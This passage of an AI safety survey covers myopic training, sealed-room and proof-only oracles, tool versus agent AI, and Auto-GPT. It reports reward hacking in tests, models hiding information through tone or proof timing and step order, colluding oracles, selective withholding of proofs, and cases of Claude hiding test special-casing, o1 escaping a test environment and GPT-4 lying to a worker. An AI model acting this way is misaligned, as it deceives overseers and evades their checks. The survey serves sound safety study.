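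As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. This mostly restored myopic behavior in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where articles could change readers' interests or drive readers away. There, the outer process produced recommenders that became accurate faster but also changed their audience more. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the result does not show how strong they are in real services.

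Later work has applied myopia to language models that complete tasks in several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps for rewards that arrive later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) scored each step only on its immediate reward and on how useful it looked to an overseer, who judged it without seeing its results. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on hidden ones.

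In another experiment, the model had to push a single block into a hole in view of a camera. It could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second block. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the original data that a neural network cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best system did not cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this to too little training, at most 3,072 steps instead of about a million.

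Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as sycophancy. MONA could remove an oracle's incentive to prepare its readers for a later answer, but a single persuasive answer is also one step, so the incentive to flatter or mislead readers in that answer would remain.

The overseer also has to judge plans without looking at their outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though nationality helped to predict the correct decision. When the overseer's approval depended on the decision that a second model made from the summary, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The drawback of relying on the overseer's foresight is that the model will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize.

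### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines myopia with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes its reward for the present episode only. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, so nothing the operator does outside can affect that reward, and the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world.

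Cohen and colleagues identify a weakness in this argument. The agent has to learn how its rewards work, and its experience fits equally well with the reward being the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter later. An agent that believed the second theory might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changed the stored number. The design therefore penalizes theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode, since modeling the outside world as well as the room should take more memory.

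With this penalty, they proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as a human mentor and very probably stops having any use for outside power. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The agent's initial set of theories includes the true one. To guarantee this, the set has to be so large that no real computer could run the agent.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory in which the agent's influence outside the room affects its reward needs more memory than the true theory. The evidence for this is indirect: among successful programs on a set of standard learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
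- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even then, the safety guarantee applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same limitation.

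The agent can also still persuade the operator to accept a wrong answer. Its reward depends on the operator's judgment, so it has an incentive to give convincing answers, but to make them correct only where the operator would notice an error. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer later and ask for the best argument against the next one. That is reasonable for a flawed research proposal, but less so for advice that people can act on only once.

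### Several oracles at once

Erasing an oracle's answer removes its influence only if nobody can get a similar answer elsewhere. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. When one oracle's answer is randomly erased, people can still read the other's. Each oracle therefore learns to predict a world that is reacting to the other oracle's answer.

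In the share-price example, suppose investors react in the same way to whichever forecast they can see. Two oracles that both start at 15% will then keep adjusting to each other until they settle at 25%, just as a single retrained forecaster would. The erasures were supposed to avoid this self-fulfilling forecast. The companies could prevent it by using the same random draw, so that both answers were erased together, but rival companies would have to cooperate, and every other influential forecaster would have to join them.

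Armstrong argues in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that similar oracles might also act together without communicating. For example, two counterfactual oracles could each have a separate 1% chance of having their answer erased before anyone reads it. Each could hide in its forecast the design for a dangerous AI that would give the other oracle the maximum reward. An oracle can gain a reward only when its own answer is erased, and when that happens, there is a 99% chance that people have read the other's answer, which contains the design that would help it.

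Neither oracle benefits from its own message, so an oracle that considered only the effects of its own answer would have no reason to include the design. But an oracle that expected a similar oracle to make the same decision might include it, because the other would then include a design too. Low-bandwidth oracles could each contribute a fragment of a design.

Armstrong stresses that whether this happens would depend on how the oracles reason, what they gain and what precautions people take. The scenario is very speculative. The oracles would have to design the AI, hide the design in a forecast and predict each other's reasoning, and somebody would then have to build it. Still, it shows that making an oracle forgetful and short-sighted may not be enough if it has many copies.

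### What training leaves undecided

Many developers would skip the erasures and train an oracle on historical data, which its answers could not have affected. Hudson and Treutlein argue that such data cannot determine which kind of oracle results. The oracle might predict what will happen after people read its answer, or what would happen if they never did. It might take into account only the present question or also its future scores, and only the effects of its own answer or also what similar systems will do. All these oracles could give the same answers and receive the same scores during training, and would start to differ only when people acted on their answers.

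Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the oracle announces 80% and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. An oracle that tries to maximize its expected score will announce 80%, because its expected squared error is then 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that simply reports its honest estimate has no reason to prefer either announcement. Hudson and Treutlein think training may favor honest reporting because it is simpler. Both kinds of oracle have to estimate the probabilities, but maximizing the score takes an extra calculation that never improves the result on historical data.

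One commenter argued that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, so the alternatives needed little discussion. The reply was that myopia was more likely than not, but nothing in the training pushed a model toward it and no known test could confirm it. Two oracles could therefore have identical training records, and their developers might not discover that one was planning ahead until people already relied on it.

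## A machine that answers only with checked proofs

Developers who can't tell what kind of oracle they have trained could accept only answers they can check without trusting it. This works best in mathematics, where a simple program can check a proof that was extremely hard to find. The narrowest oracle in the literature relies on such checking. Yudkowsky describes it in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He arrives at the design through an imagined conversation between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions must be safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to go wrong.

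### One bit and some thermite

Alice first proposes an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link for its answers. Bob replies that it could still manipulate the people who hear them. She cuts the answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies is better for the world. Bob points out that an AI with a bad goal could use even that choice to steer the future. Alice then stops asking for its opinion and settles on this procedure:

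1. People choose a mathematical statement in advance and write it in a formal language.
2. The AI searches for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel (ZF) axioms, a short list of assumptions from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.
3. A checking program goes through the proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule.
4. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nothing the AI wrote survives.

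Bob agrees that this might actually work.

A much easier question shows why the checker doesn't have to trust the AI. Suppose people ask whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Finding one by hand takes a while, but if the AI submits 83, one division confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The checker outputs 1 and discards the 83. If the question were about 8,053, which is prime, no number the AI submitted would pass.

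Accepting only checked proofs rules out false answers, provided that the checker has no bugs and the axioms don't contradict one another. It also rules out free text, so the AI can't argue for its release or flatter its operators. Nor can its answers be self-fulfilling, as when a prediction that a bank will collapse causes the collapse, because people's reactions to a theorem don't affect whether it is true.

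### What the AI can still choose

The AI can still decline to give a proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a LessWrong post about a similar design, warns that without a positive result, people can't tell whether the true answer is no or the AI failed to deliver one.

Also asking for a proof of the opposite statement helps only sometimes. If the AI provides neither proof, the axioms may not settle the question, a proof may be too hard to find, or the AI may be withholding one.

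Suppose engineers have two designs for a railway signaling system, and both can be proved to prevent collisions. If an AI proves this for the first design and submits nothing for the second, it has in effect chosen which one they build, without giving a false answer. The engineers could draw no conclusion from the lack of a proof, but they have to build something, and they will naturally prefer the design with a proof.

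An AI could also send a message through the timing of its proof. If it can submit the proof at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 ways to answer yes. The keepers can prevent this by releasing every result at a fixed time, regardless of when the proof arrived or whether it arrived at all.

If people read the proof itself, the AI has much more room to hide a message in it. A valid proof can contain unnecessary steps, and readers would struggle to tell them from the ones the argument needs. The AI could also use the order of the steps, since ten steps that don't depend on one another can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, all of which pass the check.

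People could also rebuild a discarded answer by asking many questions. To recover the factor of 8,051, they could ask whether it has one between 2 and 45 or between 46 and 89, then keep halving the range that contains it. This is harmless because 83 is the only factor between 2 and 89. But many different computer programs can meet the same specification. If people reconstructed one piece by piece, the AI could withhold proofs until their questions led to the program it preferred.

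### The Unique Games proof

The AI systems that produced mathematical proofs in 2026 used a similar checker but few of the other precautions. Their proofs are often written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

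The conjecture concerns problems so hard that people settle for approximate solutions. One such problem is to divide a group into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A known method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

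The proof has a Lean certificate, so nobody needs to trust the model to know that the formal statement follows from the axioms. But OpenAI also published the whole proof and a paper about it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people understood almost none of the new proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together some of its claims, but Lean had not checked Astra's explanation.

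Many of the other results had no such certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version could have problems. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 because of a sign error, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

Such systems also don't necessarily work in isolation. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a Lean-checked result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents produced it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

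Even a perfect checker can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. SiliconANGLE (2026) and the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) stress that experts have to check this. Suppose a company wants proof that its budget minus its spending will never fall below zero. If someone writes both amounts in Lean as natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), the proof is trivial, because Lean's subtraction for these numbers stops at zero, so a budget of 2 minus spending of 3 gives 0. The checker would correctly accept the proof even though the company could still go bankrupt.

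News that a proof exists can affect people before they see any of it. On September 11, Dor Minzer of MIT began hearing rumors that OpenAI had proved the conjecture. He and two doctoral students had proved a weaker, related result but were still writing it up. They posted a 95-page draft three days later, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) and Huxiu recount. The rumors gave them little more information than the checker's output of 1 would have.

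### True answers that weaken encryption

Much of the encryption that protects bank logins and private messages depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to break it. If an AI finds a faster method, a checker can confirm that the method works, but the check doesn't show who might use it.

In November 2026, Anthropic released papers with machine-checked proofs about lattice cryptography, a leading type of encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. One result was a new attack on some forms of it, though running the attack would require a large quantum computer. Other results strengthened the theoretical case for different forms.

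Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that using the attack against current US standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organizations to keep adopting those standards, because the older encryption is much more vulnerable to quantum computers.

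Anthropic reported no better attacks on one family of lattice systems, and the panel treated this, together with the supporting proofs, as meaningful evidence that the family is secure. That is reasonable if the model was trying its best. The lack of reported attacks would be much weaker evidence if the model had a reason to hide one, since people would see no attack whether the model had failed to find one or had concealed it.

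Separate discoveries had larger effects. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the NSA urged those responsible for national security systems to replace vulnerable encryption faster, but did not identify the affected systems. Eight technology companies supported a faster transition.

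In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They planned to finish replacing the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

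Accounts of the government's response differ. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

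### Who gains from the answer

The dispute was mainly about which people should have the answers. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. According to Constantin, the proposed rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings. Officials were also considering limits on commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

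A secret method for breaking encryption gives power to whoever has it, even if the AI that found it has no goals. A government or criminal group could use the method to spy on rivals or steal from banks. This could be disastrous, but it would not be an AI takeover, because people would still control the AI.

The AI itself would gain power if it could use the method, for instance as an agent with internet access. It could also gain influence by choosing which discoveries to reveal. Alice's procedure prevents the AI from acting on its discoveries but not from withholding them. Nothing in the public accounts of the 2026 discoveries suggests that the models acted on their discoveries or withheld any.

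Reporting only that a proof exists would help defenders more than attackers. If a checker confirmed that some feasible method could break a bank's encryption, the bank would know to replace the encryption, but a thief would not learn the method. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they disclosed that weaknesses existed but kept their methods secret.

This protection is limited, because other researchers learn from the announcement that there is something to find. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that telling AI companies to stop this research is unwise and won't work. The companies likewise argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian also wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, since people without solid information have panicked.

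### Whether such an oracle would be useful

After accepting that Alice's procedure might be safe, Bob objects that it is useless for protecting the world from other, more dangerous AIs. Alice replies that it could advance mathematics by centuries. Bob answers that AI safety researchers rarely know which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding the right thing to prove. He estimates that the oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field only a week or a month.

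The Unique Games proof supports both. A bare 1 would have been valuable because computer scientists could have stopped looking for better approximations to many problems. But the procedure would have destroyed the proof's new construction, and Moshkovitz thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from such proofs.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the design beyond pure mathematics to any yes-or-no question for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. One example is whether a delivery company can serve all its customers with ten trucks. The company would learn that a schedule exists but would still have to find one.

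Checking software that people have already written would be more useful. Engineers could write a program for a pacemaker, specify what it must never do, and ask for a proof that the program never does it. A 1 would be extremely valuable, and they would not need to read anything the AI had written. A 0 would help much less, because it would not show them whether the program had a fault or where the fault was.

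*Proofs, Not Prayers* goes further and proposes that the AI write the software as well as prove that it meets a specification. This would meet far more of the demand for AI, but people would be running a program written by the AI, with guarantees only for the properties they had thought to specify. A calculator app could give correct answers and still record everything its user typed, if the specification did not forbid it.

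Most everyday requests don't fit the design. Nobody can state as a theorem that a treatment will suit a particular patient or that a letter will comfort a friend. Even where theorems would help, people often want the AI to suggest which ones to prove. Alice proposes this near the end of the conversation, and Bob objects that an AI allowed to suggest a framework for building other AIs could hide something dangerous in it. Every theorem in the framework might be true, but the AI would still have chosen what people built.

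## A planning tool whose best plan is dangerous

People want plans far more often than theorems, and no program can check a plan line by line as it would check a proof. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, argued that an AI could still supply plans safely if it only displayed them. The essay criticized Yudkowsky's research group, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), for neglecting this possibility.

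### Showing the route without driving it

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had worked through an early version of the idea by phone and email. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the institute. Karnofsky sketched a program modeled on Google Maps, with four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants and turns this into a scoring formula.
2. It predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data.
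3. It scores the outcomes and keeps the action with the highest score.
4. It reports that action, along with its likely consequences.

An agent would differ only at step 4, where it would carry out the action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the 2012 essay, gives the example of IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores. Neither calculating the best action nor describing it instructs the system to bring anything about. Karnofsky concluded that a tool might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to trick anyone, and that a user who disliked a plan could change the request and try again.

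He also answered three objections. If a tool needed more data, it could explain why and let people collect it. If developers used a tool to improve itself, they could stop after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. Someone who rushed to build an agent to gain power would probably ignore safety research anyway, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. But he expected the danger to come from a greedy or malicious user. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

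Yudkowsky disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that even Google Maps does not examine every route, and that a program solving a harder problem would leave far more options unexamined. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A plan for a real-world problem would therefore depend on which options the search happened to find easily, as well as on the goal. He also thought nobody had explained how the program would understand the user's wishes, predict consequences, search for plans or explain them. Each of these could go wrong even if the program never acted.

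### The cheapest way to end a disease

A search over plans ranks them by how well they meet the stated goal. Anything the goal leaves out has no effect on the ranking, so a plan that sacrifices it for even a small gain on the goal will rank higher.

Suppose a health ministry asks for the cheapest way to end a mosquito-borne disease in a river delta. The tool takes this to mean that no clinic should record an infection after three years. With invented figures, its list might begin like this:

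| Rank | Plan | Cost | What the goal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the clinics that test for the disease | $2 million | People are still ill |
| 2 | Move all the residents out of the delta | $30 million | 80,000 people lose their homes |
| 3 | Drain the marshes where the mosquitoes breed | $45 million | The fishery collapses and wells run dry |
| 4 | Give everyone nets, drugs and vaccines | $120 million | Nothing serious |

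The ministry would see the problems with the top two plans and correct its request, asking the tool to count actual infections and exclude plans that force people to move. Karnofsky had this kind of exchange in mind, and it gives the tool an advantage over an agent, which might already have closed the clinics.

Draining the marshes now ranks first. The finished plan might have 60 steps, including hiring nurses and repairing roads, and the marshes would be drained by step 23, deepening a canal. An official could read and approve every step, because deepening a canal looks like routine maintenance and only a hydrologist would see that it empties the marshes. Deepening the canal also makes the plan cheap, since the ministry would otherwise have to pay for the nets and vaccines. The search therefore ranked the plan first because of its harmful step, even though causing harm is not one of the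 program's goals.

A more thorough search can make a planning tool more likely to choose a harmful plan. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 contains a harmful shortcut that makes it cheaper than every harmless plan. If the tool compares 10 plans, the chance that the cheapest one is harmful is about 1%. If it compares 1,000, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. Real plans are not independent draws, but comparing more of them still raises the risk whenever shortcuts save money and the goal doesn't count the damage.

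In Yudkowsky's own example, adapted from a reader's comment, the answer itself causes the harm. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is unavoidable and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. This outcome meets the request, since the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The example is flawed because the tool tells the patient that nothing will remove the disease, yet counts the disease as removed. The tool would also have to score its answers by how the patient reacts to them, which Karnofsky never proposed.

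Yudkowsky's broader point is that somebody has to decide what a good report is, and the obvious definitions all have problems. If a good report is one that the user believes and that turns out to be true, a self-fulfilling prophecy qualifies. If it is one that leads to a good result, a useful lie qualifies. If it is one that leaves the user happy, the best report might persuade the user to take drugs.

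### Explanations and summaries

The ministry could ask the tool to explain its plan. This works well with Google Maps, because the driver can look at the map, and a bad route wastes only half an hour. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work for harder problems. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted.

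The user then depends on a summary. Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. The most efficient plan for a large goal would probably involve steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a series of commands. Nobody could tell from these steps whether the plan ended in a cure or a massacre. If the tool counted a summary as good when people would later agree with it, a plan could meet that standard by altering people's minds until they agreed.

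Armstrong added that people can't choose the standard by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They could practice on small problems where they know the whole plan, but a method that summarizes a bus timetable well may fail on a plan that changes an entire economy.

One reader replied that Armstrong had assumed a system whose reasoning nobody could follow, whereas many programs at the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Another answered that most machine-learning methods were already hard to interpret. Karnofsky later moved toward the second view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, seemed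 to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answer. With reinforcement learning, it might also be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

### Scoring the plan or scoring the reaction

Much of the disagreement is about whether the tool scores each plan by what would happen if people carried it out or by what would happen if the tool displayed it.

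Suppose a plan to drain the marshes scores 100 points if the ministry carries it out and zero if the ministry refuses. The ministry has a 20% chance of accepting a frank description, which mentions the fishery, and an 80% chance of accepting a vague one about "improved water management". A tool that scores the expected effect of displaying the plan gives the frank version 20 points and the vague one 80, so it chooses the vague one. A tool that scores only the plan itself gives both versions 100 points, so hiding the fishery doesn't raise the score.

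*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defends AI advice partly by arguing that optimizing for the results of an action, assuming the client takes it, does not favor manipulating the client's decision, as optimizing the advice for its own results would. This is the best reply to the claim that a tool would be driven to deceive, and it fits Karnofsky's original program, which worked out the best action before reporting anything.

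The reply doesn't fix an incomplete goal. A tool that scores only the plan still ranks the drained marshes first, even if it presents that plan honestly. The reply also depends on developers keeping the two kinds of scoring apart. If they train the tool on whether users accept its plans, acceptance becomes part of the score, much as approval did for GPT-4o. Drexler concedes that competition may favor systems with "perversely appealing messages".

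Armstrong's warning about seductive plans applies mainly to tools that score plans by how people would react. Such a tool would give a low score to a plan that began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, because people would become suspicious and stop carrying it out. It would give high scores to plans that people couldn't stop, or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. A commenter saw a benefit in this, since the tool would also drop any plan that its users were sure to reject, but that protects people only from harms they would recognize. The tool would still show the ministry the plan with the canal, even though it would drop the plan to move 80,000 residents.

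### The tool as part of its own plan

Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes a separate argument that works even if the tool scores only the plans. A good plan uses the user's resources, which include the AI. If the AI is cleverer and faster than the user's staff, the best plan for almost any goal will give it a large part of the work. In the simplest case, the plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

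In the delta, mosquito numbers change with every rainfall. Under one plan, officials review the spraying schedule each month. Another plan connects the tool to weather stations and lets it send out the spraying teams every morning. The second would probably end the disease sooner and at lower cost, so an honest tool would recommend it. That recommendation follows from what works, and a human consultant might give the same advice, so the "want" in Armstrong's title is a figure of speech.

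People can reject a plan that openly includes this. Armstrong worried more about indirect versions. A plan might create an agent as a side effect or copy the tool's software into another system. It might also require so many decisions that people had to keep consulting the tool and following its advice, which would make the tool an agent in practice.

One reader argued that if a person asks for a million paperclips and then tells the tool to stop, they will not get an agent that makes paperclips forever, because such an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still create an agent. Another reader complained that nobody had defined these systems well enough to predict how they would fail. Armstrong said that he could describe a simple case in which a tool's top plan was to become an agent, but that working out how far this generalizes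 to the real world was a much longer project.

The argument is strongest for large goals that take a long time and require constant adjustment. It is weak for a simple request, such as a driving route across town, where the plan is complete as soon as it appears. Users can also exclude dangerous plans by requiring people to make every decision after the first, though they would have to accept a slower or more expensive plan.

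### Long plans and wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI links planning ability to wanting in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He defines wanting by behavior alone, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, whatever goes on inside it. Soares argues that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system can finish them reliably only if it keeps returning to its target after each one, which is nearly what he means by wanting. He calls the point nearly tautological and admits that his statement of it is vague.

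Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers chose. Evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but humans came to want good food, company and admiration, and then invented birth control.

This applies even to a tool that writes a plan and never meets the obstacles, because some plans can't be written out in advance. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan that covers the next five replies needs more than 24 million branches. People who want to win with a chess program therefore have to consult it again after each move. If they always play what it recommends, they and the program together behave like an agent whose goal is checkmate. The same is true of a long project in the world, where nobody can even list the possible surprises.

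Soares's definition fits that combined system better than it fits the tool. A system can find a plan for a goal without having that goal. A chess program can recommend the best move for White and then the best move for Black, and a person can work out how a burglar would enter a house without wanting to rob it. Soares could reply that finding a very hard plan is itself a long task that involves organizing research and getting out of dead ends, so the search would also need some persistence. That is plausible, but trying to finish a calculation is a much narrower aim than trying to change the outside world.

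Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to current AI. Its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wanting to. In one of its examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this from them. In another, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. In a third, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by telling a human worker that it had a vision impairment.

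These cases are good evidence that training can produce methods nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about tools, because in each case the model had a task to complete and some means of acting. None shows that a model which only displays plans becomes driven as its plans improve. The supplement's other main point is that companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. That is a reason to expect fewer pure tools, but not a reason to think tools will change by themselves.

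Critics also object to saying that AI "wants" things. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces people's intuitions about intelligence to their having known only intelligences that evolved. Neither objection fully answers Soares, because he makes no claim about inner desires, and a plan to drain marshes does its damage whether or not anything wanted them drained.

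Karnofsky's claim that tools should be the default picture of general AI has proved partly right. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) calls it a helpful and relatively concrete prediction. Chatbots that mainly display text became the most widely used form of general AI. But developers now run the same kinds of models as agents, which Gwern expected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* because agents would be more efficient.

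### Many planners and a human choice

Drexler's alternative is to divide the problem among several systems. He is responding to a worry, raised by Soares in an earlier paper, that a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler argues that nobody would have a reason to give one system the whole task. Separate systems would model cells, design experiments, analyze data and compare research proposals. Kidnapping a patient would not help a system that only models cells. Doctors, regulators and patients would supervise the parts that affect people, as the law already requires.

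The planning would also involve several systems, with some proposing plans and others looking for drawbacks and side effects. In the delta, a critic assigned to find damage would have a good chance of noticing the canal's effect on the fishery. Drexler thinks such systems would find it hard to collude against their users, because collusion is fragile and people can easily disrupt it. But even critics that don't collude can all miss the same problem if they learned from the same data and none of it covers the delta's groundwater.

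People would then choose from a list of good options. Drexler argues that any AI able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders could benefit from it without giving up control. He expects people to let machines decide when speed matters, such as when a missile is approaching or a share price is moving. But a long-term strategy leaves time to think, and it can include instructions for responding quickly to emergencies. Even a hurried leader could pick an option from the list.

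Drexler suggests using Pareto criteria to draw up the list without guessing what people value most. The planners drop an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If the ministry's criteria include the fishery, draining the marshes and vaccinating everyone both stay on the list, since draining is cheaper and vaccinating does less damage. The ministry can then see the trade-off and decide. But if nobody has thought of the fishery, the two plans look equally good except that draining costs $75 million less, so the planners drop vaccination before the ministry can consider it.

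Having the final choice protects people only if they examine what they are choosing. The annotation experiment on automation bias suggests that people correct an AI less when correcting it takes effort. But the annotators could have found the mistakes by working harder, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would approve a long plan they couldn't check. Someone could study Yudkowsky's DNA sequence for years without learning whether the protein folds as promised, though a laboratory could find out by making a small batch. The ministry could likewise try its plan in one village first, but it couldn't run a small test of a canal that drains the whole delta.

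## Users who turn answers into actions

A person who has to carry out a model's plan themselves can still refuse. Since 2023, many people have instead used a wrapper, a program that sends questions to a model and carries out its answers. The model can be an ordinary chatbot that only produces text, but the wrapper lets it search the web, buy things and write to strangers.

### Auto-GPT's loop

Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, published Auto-GPT in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was a free program that ran on the user's own computer and sent questions to GPT-4 over the internet. Suppose a candle maker gave it the goal of finding three beeswax suppliers and saving their prices in a file. The program would then repeat these steps:

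1. It wrote a prompt that contained the goal, a list of commands the model could choose from (such as searching the web or writing a file) and a record of what had happened so far.
2. GPT-4 replied with text in a fixed format, including a short plan and one command, such as a search for wholesale beeswax.
3. The program showed the command to the candle maker, who could approve or refuse it.
4. The program ran the search.
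5. It added the results to the record and went back to the first step, until the model replied with the command for a finished task.

The candle maker set the goal, GPT-4 chose each step, and the program carried it out and recorded the result. GPT-4 chose steps only by answering prompts, as it would have for anyone who typed the same ones into a chat window. It kept no memory between steps, so without the program's record it would have started the search for beeswax again. It could also take in only about 6,000 words at a time, so the program stored older results and added those that seemed relevant back into the prompt.

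Users could skip approving each command by switching to a continuous mode. In April 2023 an anonymous user ran a version called ChaosGPT in this mode, with the stated goal of destroying humanity. It looked up powerful nuclear weapons, posted about them on Twitter and got no further. This was a stunt, but it showed how quickly someone would give the goal of takeover to a model that had none.

Auto-GPT was also bad at ordinary tasks, and often repeated itself or lost track of what it was doing. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it will finish only about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will finish about 78% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but a small gain in reliability still makes much longer tasks possible.

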